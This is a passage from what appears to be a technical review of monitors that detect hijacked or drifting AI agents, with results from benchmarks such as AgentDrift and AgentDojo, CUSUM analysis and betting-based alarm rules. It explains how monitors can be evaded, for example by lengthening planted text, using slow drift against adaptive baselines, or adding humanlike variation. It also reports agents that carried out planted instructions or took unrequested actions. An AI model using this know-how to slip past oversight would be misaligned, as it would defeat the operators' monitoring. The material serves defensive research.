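- The tool-sequence detector, a small neural network, used the ten features and read the tool names in order.
- The word detector used the frequencies of words and word pairs in the whole trace.
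- The step detector followed DriftNet's design, which turns each step into a list of numbers representing its meaning.
- AlignmentCheck, as described earlier, had a language model judge each action against the user's request.

The researchers set each trained detector's threshold at the level that caught 80% of attacks in the training data and never adjusted it to the test data. AlignmentCheck has its own rule, which raises an alarm if the model flags any step.

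These are some of the results on AgentDrift, with precision calculated for two different shares of hijacked sessions:

| Detector | AUROC | Hijacks caught | Normal sessions flagged | Precision, 50% hijacked | Precision, 2% hijacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool counts | 0.879 | 77% | 19% | 80% | 7.6% |
| Tool sequence | 0.936 | 68% | 4.5% | 94% | 24% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 | 0.856 | 85% | 22% | 79% | 7.3% |
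| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 87% | 31% | 74% | 5.4% |

Despite its good AUROC, the tool-count detector would raise mostly false alarms if 2% of sessions were hijacked. In 1,000 sessions, it would catch about 15 of the 20 hijacks but also flag 188 of the 980 normal sessions, so a reviewer would have to look at about 12 false alarms for each real one. AUROC doesn't reflect this because it doesn't depend on how common hijacks are.

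For at least half of the alarms to be genuine, the false-positive rate f can be no higher than

f = r × π / (1 − π)

where r is the share of hijacks caught and π is the share of sessions that are hijacked. For a detector that catches 77% of hijacks, the limit is 1.6% if one session in 50 is hijacked and 0.08% if one in 1,000 is.

A test in which half the sessions are hijacked can make the harm from humanlike variation look negligible. Suppose a detector catches 77% of hijacks, and the variation raises its false-positive rate from 1.5% to 3%. Precision falls from 98% to 96% in that test, but from 51% to 34% when only 2% of sessions are hijacked.

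AgentDrift also includes normal sessions that are unusual but harmless. The tool-count detector flagged 39% of these, compared with 12% of ordinary sessions. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if all normal sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all of them were unusual. The 7.6% in the table comes from a mixture in which 27% of normal sessions were unusual.

Each ten-percentage-point increase in the share of unusual sessions therefore adds about 2.7 percentage points to the false-positive rate. Humanlike variation would have a similar effect if it made ordinary sessions look like these unusual ones. Much of it wouldn't, because the detector doesn't measure time, so a random pause wouldn't change its score.

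Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, reports a more extreme case from a small experiment. The detector looked for prompt injections by comparing a language model's answers with a statistical description of normal answers. It had an AUROC of 0.82 in the first test, but with a realistic variety of inputs, it flagged 92% of normal answers.

When the detector compared each answer only with normal answers to the same test prompt, false alarms fell to 30% and it still caught all the strong attacks. Much of the original variation must therefore have come from differences between prompts. This supports using separate baselines for the shop's refunds and complaints. But a 30% false alarm rate would still be too high for the shop, and it can't prepare a baseline for every message a customer might write.

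Yin's detector also missed 40% of the attacks in which the model followed the planted instruction but showed no sign of it in its answer. A monitor that reads the shop's emails to customers could likewise miss a hijack that affected only a refund.

### Unfamiliar tools

An agent that varies its choice of tools may call one that wasn't in the detector's training data. Abbasi and colleagues simulated this by hiding some of AgentDrift's 103 tool names at test time.

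Three of the detectors ignore the text of arguments and results. When all names were visible, the tool-sequence detector had the highest AUROC (0.936), followed by the tool-count detector (0.879) and the behavior detector (0.830). When all names were hidden, the ranking reversed. The behavior detector still scored 0.830, but the tool-count detector fell to 0.787 and the tool-sequence detector to 0.674. The more complex detectors lost their advantage when roughly half of the calls involved unfamiliar tools.

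The reversal comes from inputs that were absent from the detectors' training data. The tool-sequence detector learns a list of numbers for each tool name. All unfamiliar tools share one list, but no training trace contained an unfamiliar tool, so the detector never learned how to interpret that list. When every tool name was hidden, it flagged 74% of normal sessions, up from 4.5%. The tool-count detector had a similar problem, because the score of any trace with no familiar tools shifted toward "hijacked" by a fixed amount, whatever the agent had done.

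The researchers largely fixed this by hiding one tool name in five during training. The tool-sequence detector's false-positive rate then stayed between 5% and 7% at every level of familiarity, and its AUROC on familiar tools didn't fall. Its AUROC still fell to 0.794 when all the names were hidden, because the names contained evidence.

Rare variation can therefore cause more trouble than its frequency suggests. If the shop's agent searches the inbox instead of the order database in one session in 1,000, a detector's training data of a few hundred sessions will probably contain no examples of this. The shop could avoid the problem by including every permitted tool in the training data.

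### From one benchmark to another

Detectors trained on AgentDrift did no better than guessing on AgentDojo, with AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.52. The same kinds of detector scored between 0.74 and 0.996 when the researchers trained them on other AgentDojo tasks, so the AgentDojo traces did contain evidence of hijacks.

The word detector had an AUROC of 0.999 on AgentDrift, partly because the language model that wrote the traces used different templates for different categories. The token "2026" appeared in 74% of ordinary normal traces in the training data and in only 5% of attacked ones. In AgentDojo, five fixed phrases from the attacks appeared in 99.6% of hijacked traces and in no normal ones. A detector can score well on either benchmark by learning these differences in wording, without learning how a hijacked agent behaves.

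The step detector, a reconstruction of DriftNet, scored 0.998 on AgentDrift but 0.48 on AgentDojo. Although the original may perform differently, this drop is a reason for caution about its F1 of 0.983, which also comes from AgentDrift.

Attacked traces in AgentDrift also tended to contain shorter tool results. The tool-count and tool-sequence detectors relied on this, although an attacker can control the length of planted text. When the researchers added 1,200 characters to each planted text, the tool-count detector caught 3% of hijacks instead of 77%, and the tool-sequence detector caught none. They didn't check whether the longer texts would still have fooled an agent.

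These results also limit what any test of humanlike variation on such benchmarks could show. If a detector recognizes hijacks by a template, adding pauses or detours won't affect it much, but we could infer little from that about how a detector would perform in a real shop.

AlignmentCheck did much better on AgentDojo, with an AUROC of 0.930 using Llama 3.3 and 0.934 using Claude Sonnet 5.5. It learned from neither benchmark and never reads the tools' results, so it can't pick up attack phrases or lengths from them. It compares each action with the user's request, a comparison that means the same thing whether the agent is booking a flight or paying a bill. Abbasi and colleagues consider this a plausible explanation for the higher scores but say their design can't prove it. Meta, which released AlignmentCheck, had evaluated the detector's prompt on AgentDojo, so the scores may be somewhat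 too high.

Even so, most of the detector's alarms would be false. With Llama 3.3, it flagged 90% of hijacked AgentDojo traces and 17% of normal ones, so if 2% of traces were hijacked, 9.6% of its alarms would be real. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged 3.8% of normal traces, and the share of real alarms rose to 32%. But the Sonnet version flagged 31% of normal traces on AgentDrift, so the shop couldn't know in advance which false-alarm rate to expect.

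One likely cause is that a single suspicious step triggers an alarm. If the language model wrongly flagged 3% of steps, independently, it would raise an alarm in 17% of normal six-step sessions. Adding three humanlike actions would increase that to 24%, even if each looked no more suspicious than the other steps. An action with no purpose in the task would probably look more suspicious. Random pauses and reworded replies wouldn't affect AlignmentCheck unless they changed the agent's tool calls.

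### What detectors treat as normal

Liu and colleagues built TraceAegis, a system that learns from past traces the orders in which tools are normally used. It arranges tools in levels, so that a tool on one level leads to tools on the next, and splits each trace into shorter paths through the levels. If a clinic agent records the symptoms, gets a recommendation and then consults two departments, its trace becomes two paths, one for each department.

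A language model then summarizes the conditions under which each path is normal. If patients with knee pain and patients with arm pain both went to orthopedics, the summary lists both symptoms as reasons for an orthopedic referral. A new trace passes only if its paths are familiar and the conditions for them hold.

One detector was tested in a simulated clinic and a simulated purchasing department. In the clinic, its best version caught 96% of abnormal traces, and 97% of the traces it flagged were abnormal. These figures imply about ten false alarms among 300 normal traces. But half of the test traces were abnormal. If only 2% were, the same error rates would mean that about 37% of flagged traces were abnormal.

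TraceAegis uses only the order of tool calls and their inputs and outputs, so timing and the wording of replies don't affect it, but changes in the order of steps can matter a great deal. In a test at a technology company, one attack made an agent write its report before verifying its findings, and the swapped order revealed the attack. TraceAegis caught 132 of the 140 anomalies of this general kind.

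Suppose the shop used TraceAegis and the agent's designer shuffled the agent's steps. The agent could look up the order and the parcel in either sequence without harm once the training data included both. But if the agent sometimes issued the refund before checking the parcel, TraceAegis could learn that this sequence was normal too. By design, new traces can add relations between tools but can't remove any, so TraceAegis would keep accepting the sequence even after the designer stopped the shuffling. If the shuffling began only after training, the unfamiliar sequence would raise false alarms instead.

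In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to recognize abnormal traces and find the first bad step. They started with successful expert traces and filtered out those with faulty reasoning. They then made an abnormal version of each remaining trace by inserting an error and having another model continue from there. The resulting 63,484 traces were half normal and half abnormal.

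About a third of the abnormal traces reached the right outcome inefficiently, meaning that a shorter trace would have achieved the same result. These include traces with loops or detours. In one example, an agent in a simulated household cleaned the same object twice, and TrajAD flagged the repetition although the task succeeded.

A humanlike detour is therefore abnormal by definition. The shop could retrain TrajAD to accept detours, but TrajAD would then be worse at spotting the wasteful loops that Liu, Zhang and colleagues designed it to catch. When tested on errors rather than hijacks, TrajAD had a precision of 83% and a recall of 82% on their balanced test set, and it identified the exact faulty step in 54% of cases.

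Agents also take detours that nobody designed. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) recorded every program that coding agents ran, every file they opened and every host they contacted. It examined 88 combinations of task and model in which all three runs passed the tests. In 16 of them, at least one run did something unrelated to the task, most often making an unrequested visit to an outside service.

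Repeated runs of the same task also differed considerably. With GPT-5.6 Terra, their average similarity was 0.60, compared with 0.30 for groups that included a run of another task. A monitor that flagged every run that didn't match the previous one would raise constant alarms.

AgentSpy's security check avoids this problem by using fixed rules, such as a ban on reading private keys or contacting hosts that aren't on an approved list. In a separate test with five attacks, it raised no alarms in 25 runs without planted instructions. In another 25 runs with planted instructions, the agent carried them out 18 times, and the rules caught 14 of these but missed all four backdoors.

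The absence of false alarms is encouraging, but 25 runs are too few to show that false alarms are rare. Even if the false-positive rate were 11%, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in 25 runs. Some kinds of variation would also cause false alarms under fixed rules. For example, an agent that visited an unrelated website to seem human would break the rule on unapproved hosts each time.

### Adding up evidence within a session

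A hijack may leave one clear sign or several weak ones, and CUSUM can add up the weak ones within a single session. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) tests this on jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to ignore its safety rules. These jailbreaks add a computer-generated ending to an otherwise ordinary-looking request.

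As the model reads each token, it assigns probabilities to what might come next. The detector calculates the entropy of these probabilities,

H = −Σ p log p

which is high when the model is unsure of the next token. It estimates a typical value and spread from the operator's fixed instructions to the model, and it expresses each entropy in the user's message as a number of standard deviations above or below that value. CUSUM then adds these numbers up.

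The researchers chose 1,012 harmless prompts that were, on average, about as surprising to the model as the 1,012 attacks. A detector based on average surprise did no better than guessing. On LLaMA-2-7B, the CUSUM detector, which adds up evidence across tokens, had an AUROC of 0.88 and an F1 of 0.82. Applying a threshold to each token's entropy gave an F1 of 0.70, so most of the benefit came from adding up the evidence.

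This CUSUM subtracts no reference value to pull its total back down, so a long prompt can still raise a false alarm by chance. The published results imply that the detector flagged about one in five harmless prompts at its best F1. The researchers suggest using it as a first filter for a slower safety model. On a stream of 17,297 prompts, 4.2% of them attacks, the filter cut one such model's checks by 42%, while the combined system kept an F1 of 0.82.

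*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies CUSUM to whole conversations in which a user gradually leads a model toward a harmful answer. For each turn, the system estimates risk from the model's internal state, converts it to log-odds, subtracts the average for harmless conversations and adds the result to a running total. If the total is high but below the alarm threshold, the system simulates how the conversation might continue with an attacker and with a harmless user. A large difference between the two simulations triggers an early alarm.

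On the main benchmark, SafeDream had an AUROC of 0.908 and a false-positive rate of 7.9%, and it detected attacks an average of 1.11 turns before the model complied. Without CUSUM, it caught more attacks (94% instead of 89%) and caught them earlier, but the false-positive rate rose to 13.8%. If attacks made up 2% of cases, 19% of alarms would be real with CUSUM and 12% without it. The comparison doesn't show whether CUSUM would catch more attacks at the same false-positive rate.

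Neither system has been tested on hijacked agents, and Alshaalan and Rodrigues leave attacks through tool results to future work. Unlike a slow jailbreak, the usual hijack can do its damage in one step. CUSUM detects this kind of hijack well if the step is distinctive enough. In the earlier example, an email to a new recipient was 500 times as likely in a hijacked session as in a normal one, so it adds log 500, or 6.2 nats, to the CUSUM score. That exceeds 5.9 nats, a threshold that keeps false alarms at least 370 observations apart on average, so this one email would trigger an alarm.

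With the more sociable agent, the ratio was only 10, so each such email would add 2.3 nats. The monitor would need three of them to raise an alarm, so an attacker who sent only one would go undetected. When a hijack takes a single step, CUSUM can't make up for variation in the feature used to detect it.

### Telling agents from people

In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) measured detection as an agent's behavior became more humanlike. But their detector was meant to help a website distinguish AI agents from people and conventional bots, not to spot hijacked agents.

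The researchers recorded 1,025 sessions in which Claude used a web browser for tasks such as filling in forms and reading articles. For comparison, they used simulated bot data and recordings of people solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep bots out. They then tested the detectors on agent sessions at five levels of humanlike behavior, starting with unmodified sessions.

The detectors with separate categories for people, bots and agents identified all 2,299 agent sessions, at every level. The 1,274 modified sessions are the better test, because most of the unmodified ones were also in the training data. Detectors with only two categories, people and bots, did much worse even on unmodified agents. They misclassified between 0% and 39% of agents as people, depending on the method.

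The comparison between people and agents wasn't entirely fair, since solving a CAPTCHA involves no typing or scrolling. But the detectors found every agent even after the researchers removed the features that depended most on the task.

Humanlike variation made no difference to detection because it left traces of automation intact. Choudhary and colleagues attribute those traces to the way browser-automation software generates events, not to how the agent reasons. The result covers only agents that use this kind of software.

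This result doesn't carry over to detecting hijacks. A website compares an agent with people, whereas the shop compares its agent with that agent's own normal behavior. The agent uses the same software before and after a hijack, so signs of automation are equally common in normal and hijacked sessions and can't help tell them apart. Variation that fails to disguise an agent as a person could still hide a change in what the agent does.

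*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on finding unauthorized agents on company computers, illustrates the difference with two programs, one an agent and the other not, that run the same script and make the same pattern of connections. A detector that relies only on behavior has to flag both or neither, so the paper's detector also checks whether the program connects to a language-model service. That check would not distinguish a hijacked support agent from a normal one, because both use the same model.

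## Can slow drift be told apart from normal variation?

To detect drift, a monitor has to add up small amounts of evidence from many sessions. It can do this if it has a baseline for normal behavior, but an agent's normal behavior changes as it learns. Helm and colleagues studied how this affects a control chart, using the simulated agents described earlier, which answer questions and learn from one another.

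### From answers to a single number

The monitor uses only the agents' answers. In each round it sends every agent the same questions, and an embedding model converts each answer into a list of numbers, with similar answers getting similar lists. The distance between two agents is how much their lists differ across all the questions. The monitor calculates this distance for every pair of agents in every pair of rounds, so it also compares each agent's answers with its own answers from earlier rounds.

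It then places the agents on a line so that the gaps between them match these distances as closely as possible. Finally, it places whole rounds on another line, with two rounds closer together the more similar the group's answers were from one to the other. The control chart monitors each round's position on that line and raises an alarm when the position is too many standard deviations from the mean.

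The single number doesn't show which agent changed. Helm and colleagues also computed the positions after each simulation had finished, using every round. A live monitor would have to set its scale from an early reference period, and an attacker already active during that period could distort the scale.

### Fixed and adaptive limits

The chart's limits depend on which rounds count as normal. For the fixed baseline, the researchers estimated the mean and standard deviation from rounds 100 to 300 and never updated them. As the agents kept learning, the statistic fell below the lower limit and the chart raised repeated false alarms. For the adaptive baseline, the researchers re-estimated both numbers from the previous 200 rounds, so the limits moved with the statistic, which mostly stayed between them.

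However, an adaptive chart also adapts to harmful changes. Once a lasting shift fills the whole window, the monitor compares shifted behavior only with other shifted behavior, so alarms are no more frequent than before the shift.

In the earlier example of drift, a corrupted memory added 10 seconds, or one standard deviation, to the average refund. If refund times are independent and bell-shaped, a three-sigma chart should raise about this many alarms:

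| Baseline | Per 200 normal refunds | First 200 refunds after the drift | Every 200 after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.5 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Adaptive (last 200 refunds) | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |

With the adaptive baseline, the shop should expect only one alarm, which it could easily mistake for a false one, and it would get no further evidence. If the extra 10 seconds came from a fraud check the shop had deliberately added, though, the numbers in the table would be the same, but all of the fixed chart's 4.6 alarms per 200 refunds would be false.

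Changing the length of the window reduces one problem but worsens another. A longer window gives the monitor more time to detect a shift but also makes it slower to adjust to a legitimate one. A very short window gives poor estimates of the limits. Helm and colleagues' formula for bell-shaped data puts about 0.3% of normal observations outside three-sigma limits with a window of 200, and about 0.9% with a window of 20.

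CUSUM has the same weakness if its baseline is adaptive. While the shift is entering the window, CUSUM can add up small deviations that a control chart would ignore. Once the window has absorbed the shift, new observations look normal again and the total stops growing. With a fixed baseline, CUSUM keeps accumulating evidence of the shift, but it also accumulates deviations caused by legitimate learning.

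### When the change is gradual

To test the adaptive chart, Helm and colleagues had one of the five agents turn against the others in round 400. It began giving a fixed false answer to some questions, and the share of such answers rose to 75%. The chart raised several alarms in a row when the share rose almost at once. When the share rose slowly, the chart's limits rose along with the statistic it tracked, and the statistic mostly stayed within them.

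The slow change also did more lasting harm. The other agents' accuracy declined gradually and settled at a lower level than after the sudden change, when it dropped sharply and then partly recovered.

The researchers then ran 100 simulations with no attack, 100 with a fast attack and 100 with a slow attack that took eight times as long to reach the same peak. They set the limits at two, three and five standard deviations. The fast attack caused a clear burst of alarms at all three settings. The slow attack caused fewer at every setting, and at five standard deviations alarms were almost as rare as with no attack.

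These simulations used a simple program that looks up stored answers, because hundreds of runs with a live language model would have been expensive. A few runs with a real model gave similar results, but that model ran at temperature zero and was told to return the stored answer. In both cases, normal variation came mainly from what the agents had learned, not from how they phrased it. An agent that reworded its answers at random would add noise to the statistic, so the limits would have to be wider and somewhat faster changes could go unnoticed.

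The researchers also simulated networks of up to 100,000 agents. In one of these, 100 bad agents spread a false answer to 57% of the others, and the chart raised no more alarms than in matching runs without an attack. Some slow attacks did raise more alarms. With a smaller pool of questions, a single bad agent reached every other agent, but in networks of 1,000 or more the alarm rate rose to between 1.4 and 1.8 times normal.

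### What is proved and what is conjectured

Helm and colleagues proved that an adaptive chart's alarm rate returns to normal once its window contains only observations made after the shift. The proof assumes that observations are independent and that the shift changes only the mean. If the spread changes too, the alarm rate may not return to normal.

They also proved that some gradual changes can move the statistic a given distance while keeping the alarm rate as close to normal as an attacker likes. This holds only up to a maximum distance, and only if there are enough bad agents. The proof also relies on assumptions about how false answers affect the statistic, which the researchers didn't derive from real agents' behavior. They acknowledge that even their simulations violate the assumption of independence.

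The proof is simpler for fixed limits. If legitimate learning moves the mean well beyond them, nearly every later observation raises a false alarm.

The researchers conjecture that no monitor can both accept all legitimate learning and catch every attacker. They also suspect that a designer who knew what to look for could build a detector that catches any particular slow attack. They haven't proved either claim.

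The conjecture is most convincing for a monitor that sees only the agent's behavior, since drift and a new policy can produce identical traces. A monitor that also has the shop's current policy, or a log of what the agent wrote to its memory, has more evidence for telling them apart. Helm and colleagues expect the trade-off to persist even with that evidence, but call this an open question.

### Tests on long conversations

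*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested drift detectors on language models in 100-turn conversations. The models had to keep track of something, such as the stock in several warehouses, and answer a question at every turn. A program computed the correct answers.

When the models worked from the full conversation, their accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20, even when the questions got no harder. The decline began immediately, so a monitor had no period of normal behavior to use as a baseline.

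Quality measures that don't require knowing the correct answer gave little warning of the decline. As GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61% to 8%, the similarity between its repeated responses to the same question rose from 0.94 to 0.98, so an operator watching for erratic behavior would have seen no sign of it in these responses. The model had settled on a wrong picture of the warehouses and kept reasoning from it.

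To give the detectors a fair test, Şenol replaced the conversation history with a correct summary of the current state. Accuracy then held up, and the only drift came from planned increases or decreases in difficulty. Şenol developed two alarm rules on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to two other models, each with 18 conversations that drifted and 12 that didn't:

| Rule | Llama 3 70B, drift caught | Llama 3 70B, stable flagged | Gemma 3 12B, drift caught | Gemma 3 12B, stable flagged |
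|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM on accuracy | 6 of 18 | not given here | 1 of 18 | not given here |
| Threshold on coherence | 11 of 18 | 6 of 12 | 16 of 18 | 3 of 12 |

The CUSUM rule used the model's average accuracy over the last 20 turns, while the coherence rule checked whether consecutive steps in the model's reasoning contradicted each other. With Llama, the coherence rule flagged 61% of drifting conversations and 50% of stable ones, so an alarm was only weak evidence of drift.

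CUSUM did badly partly because Şenol had set it up so that it couldn't raise an alarm before turn 40, although some of the changes came at turn 34. A later version without this restriction caught 13 to 15 of the 18 drifting conversations, depending on the model. But the threshold that gave no false alarms on GPT-4o-mini's 12 stable conversations gave three on Llama's.

The larger problem is that right and wrong answers are noisy data. If a model is right 80% of the time, its score over 20 turns has a standard deviation of 9 percentage points by chance alone. For a threshold on the average of n answers, Şenol gives the smallest drop that a monitor can reliably detect as

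δ = (z₁σ₀ + z₂σ₁) / √n

where σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations of a single answer before and after the drop. The values z₁ and z₂ depend on the false-alarm rate and on the share of drops the monitor has to catch. For a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection, these are the smallest detectable drops from 80% accuracy, in percentage points:

| Conversations pooled | One check | Checks at every turn from 34 to 100 |
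|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 38 |
| 6 | 10 | 15 |
| 18 | 5 | 9 |

The drops in the experiment were between 10 and 30 points, so many were too small to detect in one conversation. Pooling conversations helps because their chance errors partly cancel out. This is a reason for the shop to monitor all of a day's sessions together, provided the drift affects most of them.

### Why detectors fall short of the theory

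Lorden's formula gives the shortest possible delay, but real detectors can be much slower. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) measured the difference for detectors meant to raise an alarm as soon as possible after a model begins to hallucinate, or make up statements. The test set had 2,700 generated texts, 943 of them with at least one hallucination.

The detectors used 33 measurements for each token, such as the probability the model gave it. Itkin estimated that these measurements carried 3.5 nats of evidence per token. At one false alarm per 100 tokens, the theoretical minimum delay is log(100)/3.5, or about 1.3 tokens.

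The best detectors, based on a neural network that reads the tokens in order, took an average of 11 to 13 tokens to detect a hallucination. This understates the delay because it covers only the hallucinations they caught, which were fewer than a third of the total. When Itkin counted each miss as a delay lasting to the end of the text, the average rose to between 56 and 66 tokens.

Most of the roughly ninefold gap between 1.3 and 11.5 tokens comes from lost evidence. The network compresses the 33 measurements into one score, which provided only 0.78 nats per token. This makes the expected delay 5.9 tokens, 4.5 times the minimum. Much of the original evidence was in the spread of the measurements, but a CUSUM on a single score mostly detects changes in the average.

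Recalibrating the score didn't solve this. Multiplying it by a constant has no effect on the delay, and a more flexible adjustment recovered only 12% more evidence. Itkin also measured how far repeated answers contradicted each other, which added new evidence but didn't make the trained detector any faster.

The remaining factor of about two arises because the formula assumes independent observations and a long time between false alarms. The network's scores were strongly correlated from one token to the next, and detection took too few tokens for the long-run formula to be accurate. The minimum of 1.3 tokens is also an estimate, and a different way of calculating the evidence gave 1.6.

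A poorly chosen score can therefore delay detection as much as a lot of added noise. In the shop example, adding bell-shaped noise with three times the natural variance multiplied the first-order delay by four, while compression here multiplied it by 4.5. A shop that wants faster detection should check what information its monitor discards as well as how much noise the designer adds.

Detection delays also vary widely around their average. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025) simulated networks of agents trained by reinforcement learning, and some of the agents misbehaved. The median detection delay was 71 steps, but the middle half of the delays ranged from 39 to 177.

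### Comparing an agent at two dates

An operator can question an agent on two dates and test whether its answers have changed, instead of monitoring it continuously. *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bridgeford and Helm, 2025) presents such a test, which uses the same kind of distances between answers as the control chart.

The test measures how far the agent's average answers moved between the two dates, using many answers to each question from each date. It then pools the answers from both dates, splits them at random into two groups and measures the distance between the groups. After many such splits, it reports a change if the real distance is larger than about 95% of the random ones.

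This procedure automatically accounts for natural variability. If an agent's answers vary a lot on any given day, the random groups will also differ a lot, so only a larger change will stand out. The operator can compensate by asking each question more times, which isn't possible with live refunds.

Bridgeford and Helm tried the test on 99 agents, each imitating a member of the US Congress. Each agent answered questions using its member's tweets up to a given date. For each of 14 dates from 2018 to 2024, the researchers used 100 questions on each of three topics and asked each question 25 times.

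Answers about public health changed most around the first two years of the COVID-19 pandemic. Answers about candy and chocolate showed no such pattern, and the pattern for general politics was weaker and not statistically significant. The agents changed to some extent on all three topics, so without the two control topics, the test couldn't have shown whether their views on health had shifted or their answers had changed in general.

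The shop could do something similar by asking its agent about refunds and about opening hours. If the answers to both change, the cause might be a model update that altered the agent's phrasing, but a change only in the refund answers would deserve a closer look.

The test has three weaknesses for this purpose. In simulations, it wrongly reported a change in 5–10% of unchanged agents, rather than the intended 5%. A variant that splits the answers into separate sets came close to 5% but was somewhat less sensitive. The test also doesn't identify the cause of a change. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists the prompts, the model, the retrieval system, the tools, user feedback and the rules on refusals as possible causes. Finally, the test can't distinguish drift from learning. The agents in the experiment changed, as intended, because their members of Congress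 had written new tweets. Bridgeford and Helm suggest measuring how fast an agent normally changes and then looking for departures from that rate.

### Changes too small to catch

When a change is small enough relative to the noise, even the best alarm rule detects it slowly. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* proves that if the evidence per observation shrinks in proportion to 1/γ, where γ is the average time between false alarms, the detection delay grows in proportion to γ rather than to its logarithm.

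For bell curves with standard deviation σ, a shift of d gives evidence of d²/(2σ²) per refund, so the shift at this limit, where γ times the evidence equals 1, is proportional to σ. If false alarms are 370 refunds apart (γ = 370), that shift is about 0.7 seconds when the standard deviation is 10 seconds and 1.5 seconds when it is 20. A CUSUM tuned to exactly that shift would still need about 170 refunds to detect it.

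A hidden slowdown of 1.5 seconds hardly matters to the shop, but the same limit applies to more important features. If the agent normally skips the parcel check on 0.1% of refunds, a rise to about 0.4% is roughly as hard to detect as that slowdown. If the designer has made the agent skip 2% of checks to seem human, a rise to about 3.1% is roughly as hard to detect, so more than three times as many extra unchecked refunds can go unnoticed.

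### Alarm rules that don't assume independence

Checking for drift repeatedly makes false alarms more likely. If the shop ran a weekly test with a 5% false-positive rate, and the results were independent, it would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm within a year. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, points out that any such test will eventually raise a false alarm if the operator repeats it forever.

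*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) shows how large this problem can be. It studies language models that act as judges by scoring another system's answers, and presents a method for detecting when the judge itself has changed. The method keeps 200 answers that humans have scored, and the judge rescores one of them for every five new answers it handles. The human scores never change, so a lasting change in the gap between them and the judge's scores means the judge has changed.

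On data with no change, a standard test repeated at every observation raised a false alarm in 75% of runs. A classical detector related to CUSUM, with a threshold calibrated on separate data, did so in only 8%. But when Li replaced the judge with a slightly more lenient model, that detector caught the change in only 8% of runs. A rule based on betting raised false alarms in 3% of runs and caught the change in 97%, or in 83% on a second dataset.

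The betting rule can be illustrated with parcel checks. Suppose that a normal refund skips the check with a probability of at most 1%, whatever happened in earlier sessions. The monitor starts an imaginary bet of one unit at every refund. A skipped check multiplies all current bets by 10, and a completed check multiplies them by 10/11. At a skip rate of 1%, the average multiplier is

0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 10/11 = 1

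so the bets don't grow on average while behavior is normal. The total rises by at most one unit per refund, the amount of the new bet. If the alarm threshold is 1,000 units, false alarms are therefore at least 1,000 refunds apart on average.

During a long run of completed checks, the total settles at about 10 units. One skipped check raises it to 110, and a second in a row raises it to 1,110, which triggers the alarm.

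The argument doesn't require refunds to be independent, only that the 1% limit holds at each refund given everything that came before. *E-detectors* (2022) develops this idea into a general method, and *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes the resulting rules as the first with a guaranteed average run length for many problems in which the shape of the data's distribution is unknown. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) also proves its limits on false alarms without assuming independence.

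The guarantee still depends on a correct description of normal behavior. If a busy warehouse system makes the agent skip 5% of checks for an afternoon, the 1% limit is wrong for that afternoon, and false alarms may come sooner. A similar rule for refund times would fail while the server is slow if it assumed that the expected time for the next refund is always 60 seconds.

An average run length doesn't rule out an early false alarm. With a threshold of 1,000, the chance of one within the first 100 refunds can be as high as 10%. *Non-partitioned e-detectors* also gives a stricter rule that limits the chance of ever having a false alarm. This rule gives later bets smaller stakes, so a change that begins late needs more evidence to trigger an alarm.

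Controlling false alarms also does not guarantee fast detection, since a monitor that never raised an alarm would meet that requirement. The delay analysis in *E-detectors* typically assumes that observations after the change are independent of those before it. Farran's monitor, which has a similar guarantee on false alarms, detected changes about as often as the strongest alternatives but took much longer when the drift affected only part of the data.

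A fixed test set, like Li's fixed set of answers, could partly avoid the choice between fixed and adaptive baselines. The shop could keep 200 old return requests with known correct outcomes and regularly run its agent on them with simulated tools. New customers and products wouldn't affect the results. A new refund policy would, but the shop would know about it and could correct the expected outcomes. The test would miss drift in situations the requests don't cover, such as a false memory about a single product.

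A baseline can also change at set moments instead of continuously. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) tested this by replacing a larger language model with a smaller one. The new model's miss rate was 9.9% after recalibration on fresh data, just under the 10% target, but 16.4% with the old calibration. The monitor kept the evidence it had accumulated before the switch and still detected later drift in 88–89% of runs.

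## Can a monitor use variation that it knows about?

The shop's random pause hides hijacks because the monitor can't separate the pause from the rest of a refund's time. But a computer usually generates random numbers from a seed, a starting number that determines the whole sequence. A monitor that has the seed can calculate every pause exactly, though nobody without it can predict the next one. The timing then still seems humanlike to customers but adds no noise for the monitor. In some cases, the known noise makes an intruder easier to detect.

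### Subtracting a known pause

Suppose a program outside the agent calculates each pause from a secret seed and the session number. The monitor repeats the calculation and subtracts the pause from the refund time. In these four invented refunds, a hijacked agent skipped the parcel check in the third:

| Refund | Total time (seconds) | Pause (seconds) | Remainder (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 | 41 | 56 |
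| 2 | 71 | 8 | 63 |
| 3 | 84 | 52 | 32 (alarm) |
| 4 | 118 | 49 | 69 |

A monitor that had only the total times would need a threshold of 48 seconds, and the third refund would pass easily. After the subtraction, the monitor can use the original threshold of 37 seconds, which catches that refund. The share of missed hijacks falls from 69% to 25%, and the first-order delay for a 10-second drift falls from 39 refunds to 12, the same as with no pause. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, because a monitor that has both the noisy times and the noise can subtract the noise.

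A log of the pauses would work as well as a seed, provided the agent can't write to it. Otherwise, an attacker could plant text that gets the agent to record a shorter pause than the real one, which would make a hasty refund look normal. The timer doesn't have to be exact. If the real pauses typically differed from the calculated ones by two seconds, the spread of the remainders would rise only from 10 seconds to 10.2.

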